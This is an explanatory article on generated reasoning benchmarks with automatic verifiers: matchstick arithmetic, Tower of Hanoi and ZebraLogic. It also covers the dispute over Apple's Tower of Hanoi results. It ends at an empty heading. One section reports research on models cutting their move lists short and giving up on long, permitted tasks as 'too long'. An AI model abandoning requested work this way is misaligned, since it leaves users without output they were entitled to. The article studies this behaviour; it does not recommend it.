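# Synthetic reasoning benchmarks with verifiable answers (Tower of Hanoi, ZebraLogic, MathGAP) and their use in testing learning from feedback

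## What is a synthetic reasoning benchmark with verifiable answers?

A synthetic reasoning benchmark tests reasoning with problems that a computer program generates. This program, the generator, can produce as many new problems of a given kind and difficulty as the tester wants. Another program, the verifier, checks each answer against the rules of the problem or a known solution. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how well AI systems reason. Because the verifier needs no human judge, they can also give its results to the system as feedback and see whether the system improves. Well-known examples are Tower of Hanoi (moving disks between pegs), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MathGAP (arithmetic word problems).

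These benchmarks test language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples.

### Generator, difficulty and verifier

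*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), a set of 400 generated tasks, defines a task as a triple E = (I, P, R), where I is a template with blanks, P is a generator and R is a verifier. The generator draws parameters p at random for a difficulty level d, a whole number from 0 upward. Filling the template with p gives a concrete problem, called an instance, and the verifier for that instance scores the model's output o as a number, R(o). In a sorting task, for example, d controls the length of the list, p holds the numbers in it, and the verifier sorts the list with an ordinary program and compares the result with the model's output.

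A sorting program would do the job better than a language model. Zeng and colleagues compare the exercise to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand when calculators exist, since only the verifier may run code. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one. A generator can make a Sudoku by filling in a complete grid and blanking out some cells, and the verifier only has to look for repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes. Neither step requires a program that solves Sudokus.

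Zeng and colleagues designed each task so that solving a harder instance includes solving an easier one. For example, anyone who can sort eleven numbers can sort ten, because putting a new smallest number at the front turns the ten-number problem into an eleven-number one. Making a puzzle larger doesn't always guarantee this, so difficulty has to be set with some care.

A rollout is one attempt by a model at one instance, from prompt to final answer. The verifiable reward is the score the verifier gives that attempt, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The reward can cover more than correctness. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of over 100 generators and verifiers, gave models 1.0 for a right answer and a further 0.2 for putting it in the requested format. Rewards rose sharply at the start of training partly because the models learned the format,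 so the paper reports accuracy separately.

### A worked case: matchstick arithmetic

A matchstick arithmetic problem is a false equation in Roman numerals, laid out in matchsticks, that the solver must make true by moving a single stick. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) used these problems in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* to study how people get past an impasse. Under their rules, the solver may not discard the stick, V and X always consist of two slanted sticks, and a slanted stick never counts as an I.

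For example, the equation VI = VII + I, or 6 = 7 + 1, is false. Moving one upright stick from the VII to the VI gives VII = VI + I, or 7 = 6 + 1, which is true.

A generator can make this puzzle by working backwards from the solution. It starts with the true equation VII = VI + I, moves one stick, and keeps the result if it is a readable but false equation, such as VI = VII + I. The puzzle always has a solution because the solver can undo the generator's move.

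The verifier needs the starting equation and the proposed one. It breaks both into sticks, then checks that exactly one stick has moved, that every symbol is legal, and that the arithmetic is correct. If the starting equation is VI = VII + I, the answer VII = VI + I passes. Removing the upright stick from the plus sign gives VI = VII − I, which is arithmetically correct but fails because it has eleven sticks instead of the original twelve. The verifier also has to allow for unusual solutions. III = III + III is solved by turning the upright stick of the plus sign sideways to give III = III = III, which a program that expects exactly one equals sign would wrongly reject.

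For VI = VII + I, the tester could just as well store the answer VII = VI + I and compare, since Knoblich and colleagues chose problems with a single solution each. But IV = V + I (4 = 5 + 1) has two correct solutions that each move one stick. The solver can move the first stick of IV to the other side of its V, giving VI = V + I, or move it across the equals sign to the front of the other V, giving V = IV + I. If only one of these is stored, a model that finds the other gets a 0, and a model that learns from that score learns that a correct answer is wrong.

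Puzzles that are not hand-picked often have more than one valid answer. For *MathSticks*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that tries every legal one-stick and two-stick move on equations in seven-segment digits (the kind on a pocket calculator) and keeps the moves that make the equation true. It found 1,411,388 solvable puzzles, 56.88% of which had more than one valid correction. The share would presumably be lower if only one-stick moves counted.

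Gilbert Obermair, an Austrian puzzle author, printed one solution to a two-stick Roman numeral puzzle in a 1975 book, but the puzzle has five. Slisko (2025), in *Helping puzzle-solvers find solutions missed by a famous puzzle author*, gave the puzzle to 21 students and told them how many solutions to look for. The students gave 71 correct answers, only 13 of which matched the book, so marking against the printed solution would have rejected the other 58. They also gave 22 wrong answers. The most common of these moved three sticks instead of two, and a marker who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted it.

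Difficulty in matchstick arithmetic depends less on the size of the numbers than on the kind of move. In the first experiment by Knoblich and colleagues, the median solver needed 40 seconds when the stick moved from one numeral to another, and 155 seconds when the solution also changed a plus into a minus. Problems of the III = III = III kind reached the five-minute limit. In a second block of problems, this order of difficulty disappeared, and the III = III = III kind took a median of 10 seconds.

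Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, wrote 25 new problems in five types and gave 189 people five problems each. After every attempt the screen showed whether the answer was right, and people could try again for up to four minutes. They solved 47.5% of the problems overall, including 80.7% of the easiest type and 19.2% of the hardest. Estimated accuracy rose from 32% on the first problem to 75% on the fifth among people whose problems were all of one type, but stayed between 32% and 39% among people who got a new type each time. A right-or-wrong signal was enough for people to learn a method and reuse it, which makes the task an interesting test of learning. Nasvytis, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, wrote a generator and a verifier for the task and gave it to a language model, alongside Tower of Hanoi, ZebraLogic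 and MathGAP.

The way the puzzle is presented also affects how well people and models solve it, even when the rules stay the same. Vallée-Tourangeau, Weller and Villejoubert (2011), in *Distributed Cognition and Insight Problem Solving*, found that people who could handle magnetic sticks solved more of the harder problems than people who only saw the problems on paper. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 14 models that Ji and colleagues tested in 2025, solved 60% of their puzzles when given the equation as text with the picture, and 38.5% when given only the picture. Some of its errors with the picture alone came from misreading the digits rather than from poor reasoning.

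### Learning, and what to hold out

A model can learn from verifiable rewards in two ways. Parametric learning changes the model's weights, usually through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded rollouts more likely. Non-parametric learning leaves the weights alone and changes the text the model is given, for example by rewriting the instructions or adding notes on earlier attempts. It therefore also works on models that outsiders can use only through a company's service, and a person can read what the model has "learned".

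The tester has to keep the problems used for learning apart from those used for the final score. Nasvytis, Han and colleagues let their methods learn from 5, 10 or 100 problems per task, then measured held-out accuracy, the share of a separate set of 100 problems that the methods solved. A program that generates problems makes this easy, since the tester can produce another batch.

Researchers choose how different the held-out problems are from the training problems, and this choice affects what the score measures. Problems from the same generator at the same difficulty test whether a method has learned the task at all. Harder problems test easy-to-hard generalisation, the ability to solve problems harder than those seen in training or in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues went further by holding out 50 whole tasks and testing the model on 50 problems from each, 2,500 in total.

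The problems in a generated benchmark can vary, so scores from different groups may not be comparable. Nasvytis, Han and colleagues measured OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at 17.9% on Tower of Hanoi and 68.1% on matchstick arithmetic before any learning. Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, tested the same model on the same two tasks and got 26.3% and 73.7%. Different problem settings or model settings could explain the gap. A gain from learning is meaningful only relative to a baseline measured on the same held-out problems.

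### Why researchers generate their tests

One reason to use synthetic benchmarks is contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Models train on much of the public internet, which includes published exams. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares results on two editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was no harder, but models scored lower. The models had probably seen the 2024 problems or discussions of them in training, though the comparison can't prove it.

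New instances help because the model can't have memorised the exact problem. How much they help depends on how many different instances the generator can make. Only 0.11% of the puzzles by Ji and colleagues, around 1,550, are at the easiest level, and a model could in principle memorise that many. Tower of Hanoi in its standard form, with all disks starting on one peg and ending on another, has exactly one instance for each number of disks. Its protection against memorisation comes from the length of the answer, but many textbooks give the general method.

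Synthetic benchmarks also let a tester raise the difficulty without changing the rules, so a drop in the score has fewer possible causes. Exam questions, by contrast, differ in subject, wording and trickiness all at once. Stojanovski and colleagues separately adjust a problem's size (such as the number of nodes in a graph), its structure, and surface features such as variable names. When they moved from easy to hard settings, the score of o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, dropped by 71.9% on code tasks and 33.8% on graph tasks.

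Generating problems can also cost less than collecting them. Zeng and colleagues estimate that DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems that other researchers collected and cleaned for training, cost about $138,000 and took about 127,000 hours of GPU time. Once written, a generator makes new problems at almost no cost, but writing the 400 generators in RLVE took manual work by experts.

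The verifier always gives the same answer the same score, but it can only score answers it can parse. Some of the models that Ji and colleagues tested described their move in ordinary prose when the task asked for a code such as Move (A0, C3), so the program could not score them even when the idea was partly right. A score for the final answer also doesn't show how the model reached it.

### History

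Generated tests are older than today's language models. In 2015 Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook released bAbI, twenty question-answering tasks built from a small simulated world in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, which uses a small grammar to generate commands such as "jump twice" and the matching action sequences. Their neural networks did almost perfectly on randomly held-out commands but mostly failed on an early easy-to-hard split, in which the test required longer action sequences than the training data. PlanBench, by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues (2022), added planning problems such as rearranging stacks of blocks and checked answers with a program that accepts any valid plan.

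These benchmarks were built mainly to test models. From 2025 on, collections such as Reasoning Gym and RLVE also provided generators for training problems, and *TRON* (2026) extended the idea to images, with 520 tasks that draw a new one for every question.

### The three main benchmarks

Shojaee and colleagues introduced Tower of Hanoi as a test of reasoning models, and Andreas Opedal and colleagues introduced MathGAP in a 2024 paper. In *ZebraLogic* (2025), Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues measure a puzzle's difficulty partly by running Z3, a standard logic-solving program, on it and counting conflicts, the dead ends where the program has to back up.

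| Benchmark | What the generator produces | What sets the difficulty | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | A stack of disks to move from one peg to another | The number of disks | That every move is legal and the disks end up on the target peg |
| ZebraLogic | A logic-grid puzzle with a list of clues | The number of possible grids, and Z3 conflicts | That the completed grid is the one that fits all the clues |
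| MathGAP | An arithmetic word problem | The size and shape of the proof tree, a diagram of the solution steps | That the final number is correct |

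## What does Tower of Hanoi measure?

Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each added disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution, but the method stays the same. The puzzle therefore mainly measures whether a language model can carry out a long, familiar procedure without a mistake. It became a prominent test of reasoning models in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that several of them failed completely beyond about eight disks, though other researchers disputed what that failure meant.

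### Rules and solution

The puzzle has three pegs, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and n disks, numbered from 1 (the smallest) to n (the largest). All the disks start on peg 0 with the largest at the bottom, and the goal is to rebuild the stack on peg 2. Only the top disk of a peg can move. The shortest solution for three disks takes seven moves:

| Move | Disk | From | To | Peg 0 afterwards | Peg 1 afterwards | Peg 2 afterwards |
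|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The method is recursive, so the solution for n disks contains the solution for n − 1 disks. The solver moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. In the table, moves 1 to 3 take disks 1 and 2 to peg 1, move 4 takes disk 3 to its final place, and moves 5 to 7 put disks 1 and 2 on top of it.

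This method shows that mₙ, the smallest number of moves for n disks, is at most 2mₙ₋₁ + 1. The textbook *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) also proves that no solution can be shorter. The largest disk has to move at least once, and it can't move until all the others are on a single peg, which takes at least mₙ₋₁ moves. After its last move, the others are again on a single peg and still have to move on top of it, which takes at least mₙ₋₁ more. So mₙ is exactly 2mₙ₋₁ + 1. Since m₀ = 0, the next values are 1, 3, 7 and 15, and in general mₙ = 2ⁿ − 1.

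Shojaee and colleagues, the Apple researchers, ask the model for a list of moves, each giving a disk, a starting peg and a destination. Their verifier is a simulator that keeps track of the disks and plays the list move by move. For each move it checks that:

- the peg numbers are 0, 1 or 2
- the starting peg holds a disk
- the named disk is on top of that peg
- the disk doesn't land on a smaller one

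After the last move, the checker checks that the whole stack is on peg 2. If the second move in the example had sent disk 2 to peg 2, that move would have failed, because disk 1, which is smaller, was already there.

The simulator accepts solutions that are longer than necessary, and it doesn't flag legal moves that lead the wrong way. For example, if a model starts the three-disk puzzle by moving disk 1 to peg 1 and then follows the usual pattern, it builds a complete stack on the wrong peg. Every move is legal, so only the final check fails. The actual mistake may therefore come before the first error the simulator records.

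### Execution rather than search

The difficulty of Tower of Hanoi doesn't come from having to search through many possible moves. Any arrangement offers at most three legal moves, because the smallest disk can go to either of the other pegs and at most one other disk can move. A puzzle with n disks has 3ⁿ legal arrangements, or only 6,561 for eight disks, since each disk can be on any of three pegs and its size fixes its place in the stack.

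The solver doesn't need to look ahead either, because the shortest solution follows a rule that a person with a real set of disks can apply for hours. Every odd-numbered move moves disk 1, always in the same direction around the pegs. In the table, it goes from peg 0 to 2, 1, 0 and 2 again. (With an even number of disks, it goes the other way.) Every even-numbered move is the only legal move that doesn't move disk 1.

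Tower of Hanoi is difficult for a language model because it has to work out where every disk is from its own text, hundreds of times in a row, and one wrong move makes the answer wrong. Adding disks gives the model more moves to track without making any single move much harder.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L moves in a list right with probability p^L. The table shows this probability for two values of p.

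| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 81% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves 77% of 8-disk puzzles but under 2% of 12-disk puzzles. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally reliable at every size. Success falls fastest where the number of moves is about 1 divided by the error rate, here about 1,000 moves, or 10 disks. Halving the error rate moves that point by only one disk. A model that solves 11 disks as often as another solves 8 makes about an eighth as many errors per move.

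### The Apple study

Shojaee and colleagues tested models in pairs, comparing a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning steps, or "thinking", with one that doesn't. One pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. The other was DeepSeek-R1 and the standard model it was built on, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, but only on its final answers, because OpenAI didn't show the model's thinking. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. Besides Tower of Hanoi, the study used River Crossing, Checker Jumping and Blocks World.

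On easy versions of the four puzzles, models without thinking did as well as thinking models or better, and wrote much less. The thinking models did better on medium versions, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. On Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks.

The models' thinking got longer as disks were added, up to about the point of collapse, and then got shorter, most clearly in o3-mini. With one to four disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the right solution early and then tried wrong ones. With eight or more, almost none of the solutions it tried were right.

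The simulator also showed that the answers typically first broke a rule around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks. The models still failed at about the same sizes when the prompt included the recursive algorithm. The study describes this as surprising, since following a method should take less work than finding one. It's less surprising if the models could already work out the method but failed to carry it out.

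### Does a constant error rate explain the results?

A constant error rate per move explains part of the drop in accuracy as disks are added. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at 8 disks, which takes at least 255 moves, and none at 9 disks, which takes at least 511. To solve 18.2% of attempts at 255 moves, a model must get each move right about 99.3% of the time. With the same accuracy per move, it would solve only about 3% of attempts at 9 disks, so zero successes in 25 attempts would not be surprising.

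Other results fit a constant error rate less well. With 10 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first recorded error at around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it should solve the 5-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but its score was nearly perfect. With 12 disks it failed before move 50, which a constant error rate doesn't explain, because the solutions for 10 and 12 disks begin with the same moves.

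Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested this more directly. They kept the puzzle at 10 disks and asked for only the first c moves, varying c to change the length of the answer. They shuffled the numbers on the disks so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and gave the models a rule for which disk to move at each step. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as c grew.

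The accuracy curves didn't match a constant, independent error rate. Raju and Netrapalli propose instead that many small inaccuracies in how the model attends to earlier text add up over the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate r, and the other, q, is roughly the number of ways in which the answer can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

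accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)).

The table compares this with a constant error rate, with both set to give 50% at 100 moves.

| Moves requested | Constant error rate | Accumulating errors (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

When errors accumulate, scores are nearly perfect on short answers and then fall more steeply. Claude's results at 5 and 10 disks are closer to this pattern. This doesn't prove that the errors arise in the way Raju and Netrapalli suggest, because they derive the formula from several simplifying assumptions, and a version with a different growth rate fits their data about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition, possibly because the model changed its method with the length of the numbers. But the models in this experiment had a simple rule to follow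 and still collapsed, so a model can collapse without failing to find the method.

### Output length

Within days of the Apple paper, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that Apple's results came from the design of its tests. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen counted about 10 tokens per move, so the list of moves for n disks takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. This comes to 2,550 tokens for 8 disks, 10,230 for 10, 40,950 for 12 and 81,910 for 13. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could have written out the solution for 13 disks.

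The objection doesn't explain a collapse at 8 disks, where the list takes up only 4% of the limit. Lawsen originally assumed that the models write the whole list again at every step of their thinking, so they would reach the limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to the observed collapse. After commenters pointed out that the models don't do this, Lawsen corrected the paper to acknowledge that the collapse comes well before the limit.

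In the revised Apple paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above 12 disks and pointed out that the first errors come long before the end of the move list. Twelve disks may still be too many for the token limit, because their prompt tells the model to write out the complete list each time it tries a solution in its thinking, and again in the answer. Two copies for 12 disks take about 82,000 tokens. At 10 disks there is room for six copies, so the limit is a much less likely explanation for the results at 8 to 10 disks.

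The corrected version of Lawsen's paper instead argues that the models stop early by choice. It quotes a model that cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often this happens. They gave six models puzzles with up to 12 disks, all within the models' limits, and used a panel of language models to find answers that gave up because the task was "too long". They call this "context anxiety".

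| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up, citing length |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The top two are the reasoning models that the Apple study relied on most, so this is a problem for its conclusions. It's unclear how the Apple scores counted such answers, because the study left out attempts that didn't follow the requested format. A score of 18.2% isn't possible with 25 attempts (4 successes would be 16% and 5 would be 20%), so the filter probably removed some attempts at that size.

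In the other four models, most failures were wrong answers rather than early stops. Igbinedion and colleagues also trained OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b on solutions that didn't mention running out of room. On 7-disk puzzles, a size missing from the training data, the rate of such remarks fell from 63% to 34%. The share of puzzles solved rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, so wrong moves were a bigger problem for this model than stopping early.

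### Randomness and the supplied algorithm

Another objection was that the errors came from the way models choose tokens. A model normally picks each token at random, favoring likelier ones, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. The list of moves for 10 disks is about 10,000 tokens long. Lawsen calculated that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would write that many tokens without a mistake less than 37% of the time.

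Shojaee and colleagues replied by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. It still collapsed, at 8 disks instead of 9, so random choice was not the main cause. But this doesn't rule out accumulated errors in general, because the most likely token can itself be wrong.

Critics also questioned the finding that giving models the algorithm didn't help. Models have probably seen the Tower of Hanoi algorithm many times in training, so putting it in the prompt may add nothing. In response, the revised Apple paper reports a similar test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either, but that algorithm was a search that tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. It leaves the model with nearly all of the original work, so the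 test is weak evidence of whether models can follow a direct method.

### River Crossing

The clearest mistake in the Apple study was in a different puzzle, River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle then has no solution for six or more pairs, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles.

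Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* that the river-crossing puzzle with n pairs and a boat for k people has a solution if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions, ten times each. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three.

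The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the model only has to repeat one pattern. When the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back each time, and nobody is ever apart from their own agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are few valid solutions and no simple pattern to repeat. River Crossing therefore mostly tests search, and adding pairs doesn't always make it harder.

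The revised Apple paper keeps only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It responds that the models mostly failed at three pairs anyway, where a solution takes 11 crossings. That result still holds for the models it tested. But the paper's original claim, that models fail River Crossing at all larger sizes, rested partly on unsolvable puzzles.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and notes in a footnote that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

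The result supports only the conclusion that these models can produce the recursive method, so their failures on long move lists don't come from being unable to state it. The program is only a few lines long, and the computer that runs it makes the moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to see whether models can carry out the steps themselves. Writing a program and listing the moves test different abilities, and a model can pass one test and fail the other.

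### Solving the puzzle in stages

Answer length does not seem to be the only problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues broke the puzzle into short answers. They asked for a few moves at a time on puzzles with 3 to 10 disks, starting each new prompt from the position the previous answer had reached. In ten attempts per size, the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and had trouble from 4 disks. They rarely broke a rule, but they often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

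Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, later solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without thinking, for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position.

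One call per move would not have been enough. At 99.9% reliability, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. MAKER therefore asks for the same move several times, until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the vote picks the right answer is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

With p = 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of finishing all 20 disks, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

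Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini never made an error on the same move twice. The full run did contain a few difficult moves, one of which took 18 rounds of voting. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. The system discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.

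When a model made each move in a fresh call, its error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. A constant error rate fits poorly when a model writes the whole list of moves in one answer, because errors can build up over the long text.

MAKER probably succeeded where the staged prompts failed because it supplied the strategy and the previous move with every call. Without them, a model that starts mid-puzzle has to work out where it is in the plan. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that most of o4-mini's errors on Tower of Hanoi came from choosing the wrong move, not from misrecording the result of a move.

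The same method doesn't work on every puzzle. With the strategy supplied and one call per move, o4-mini got each Tower of Hanoi move wrong at most 8% of the time, for up to 12 disks. On Checker Jumping, it got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time, often because it lost count in a long row of identical checkers. Tower of Hanoi positions are easier to record because every disk has its own number. Voting picks the wrong answer on moves the model usually gets wrong. With 13 checkers per side, voting alone never solved Checker Jumping, but the model solved it in 76% of runs when Pushkin and Abbé also had it predict eight moves ahead from neighbouring positions and pooled the predictions.

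MAKER's 20-disk run is evidence about the whole system, not only the model. Human researchers chose the strategy and divided the task into moves, and an ordinary program stored the position and counted the votes. A person with a real set of disks and enough time can solve 20 disks the same way.

### Results from newer models

Newer models still become much less accurate on larger puzzles when they have to write the whole solution in one answer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen et al., 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on Tower of Hanoi and eight other kinds of puzzle. Across the puzzles, accuracy was high at small sizes and then dropped abruptly, often by more than half. The size at which it dropped varied by puzzle, and longer thinking didn't reliably help.

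Utsho and colleagues take the abrupt drop as a sign that the models rely on pattern matching, because they expect real algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually. Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of this, since a solver that follows the correct algorithm but makes an error once in a thousand moves would also drop from 77% to under 2% with four more disks. To tell pattern matching from occasional slips, a tester would have to look at the errors, for example to see whether they fall at random points or always at the same kind of move.

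Findings about the puzzle size at which models fail also go out of date quickly. In tests by Igbinedion and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b solved 76.7% of 5-disk puzzles and 3.3% of 7-disk puzzles before any extra training, while the larger models from early 2025 in the Apple study could often solve 7-disk puzzles. Models released later in 2026 may solve larger ones. But because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even a large improvement in reliability adds only a few disks to the largest puzzle a model can solve.

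## What does ZebraLogic measure?

ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles that test whether a language model can combine many clues into one consistent solution. Unlike in Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule determines each move, the solver has to work out which clues to combine next. On harder puzzles, it may also have to try an assumption and drop it when it leads to a contradiction. Lin and colleagues reported in *ZebraLogic* that scores collapsed on large puzzles and suggested that the limit might be inherent. Newer models' scores collapse at larger puzzle sizes.

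Bruun and Smart (2025), in *MultiZebraLogic*, trace the name to a puzzle first published in 1962, which asked who owns the zebra.

### The puzzle

A puzzle has N houses in a row, numbered from left to right, and M attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. Each attribute has N possible values, and every house gets a different one. Only one assignment of values to houses satisfies all the clues.

A ZebraLogic puzzle is a constraint satisfaction problem, in which the solver must assign values to variables so that every condition holds. Each cell of the grid is a variable. For example, x(Drink, 2) is the drink in house 2. The setup requires each value to appear in exactly one house, and the clues supply the remaining constraints.

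The example in the paper has three houses and three attributes: names (Eric, Peter and Arnold), drinks (milk, water and tea) and hobbies (photography, cooking and gardening). Each attribute's three values can be arranged across the houses in six ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible grids before any clues are applied. The table shows how many grids still fit as each clue is added.

| Clue | As a constraint | Grids left |
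|---|---|---|
| 1. Arnold is not in house 1 | x(Name, 1) ≠ Arnold | 144 |
| 2. Eric drinks milk | x(Name, k) = Eric exactly when x(Drink, k) = milk | 48 |
| 3. The photographer is not in house 1 | x(Hobby, 1) ≠ photography | 32 |
| 4. The cook lives directly left of the milk drinker | if x(Hobby, k) = cooking, then x(Drink, k + 1) = milk | 6 |
| 5. Arnold drinks water | x(Name, k) = Arnold exactly when x(Drink, k) = water | 3 |
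| 6. The milk drinker is not in house 2 | x(Drink, 2) ≠ milk | 1 |

Clue 4 also implies that the cook doesn't live in house 3, which has no neighbor on the right. The formula applies only to houses 1 and 2, so it doesn't include this requirement. Lin and colleagues treat it as an implicit constraint, without which the puzzle would have more than one solution.

A person would solve this puzzle by deduction instead of counting grids, and the quickest start is to combine clues 4 and 6. Clue 4 places someone to the left of the milk drinker, so milk can't be in house 1, and clue 6 rules out house 2. Milk is therefore in house 3, along with Eric (clue 2), and the cook lives in house 2 (clue 4). Arnold isn't in house 1 (clue 1) and Eric lives in house 3, so Arnold lives in house 2 and drinks water (clue 5). That leaves Peter and tea for house 1. The photographer isn't in house 1 (clue 3) and the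 cook lives in house 2, so the photographer lives in house 3 and the gardener in house 1.

| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |
| Hobby | gardening | cooking | photography |

Every step here follows from what the solver already knows, so there is no need to guess or go back.

### How the generator makes a puzzle

The generator works backwards from a solution, like the matchstick generator. It picks M attributes, always including the name, and fills the grid at random. It then lists every true clue that its templates can express. For the grid above, the list would include "Peter is in house 1", "the gardener lives directly left of the cook" and "Arnold does not drink milk". Other templates produce clues that two people are neighbors, that one lives somewhere to the left of another, or that one or two houses lie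 between them.

The full list of clues gives away the solution, so the generator deletes some. It removes one clue at a time and uses a solver to check whether the remaining clues still allow only one grid. If they don't, it puts the clue back. It stops when removing any remaining clue would allow more than one grid. The example has reached that point, and without clue 6, for instance, three grids fit.

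Direct clues, such as "the tea drinker lives in house 3", are selected for deletion more often than negative ones, so the remaining clues tend to be less informative on their own. The finished puzzles have 10.4 clues on average.

Because the solution is unique, the verifier can compare the model's grid with the stored one, unlike in matchstick arithmetic. The main score counts a puzzle as solved only if every cell is right. A second score gives the share of cells that are right. Random guesses that follow the puzzle's setup would get about a quarter of the cells right across the dataset, since in a puzzle with N houses each value has a one-in-N chance of landing in the right house.

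### Two measures of difficulty

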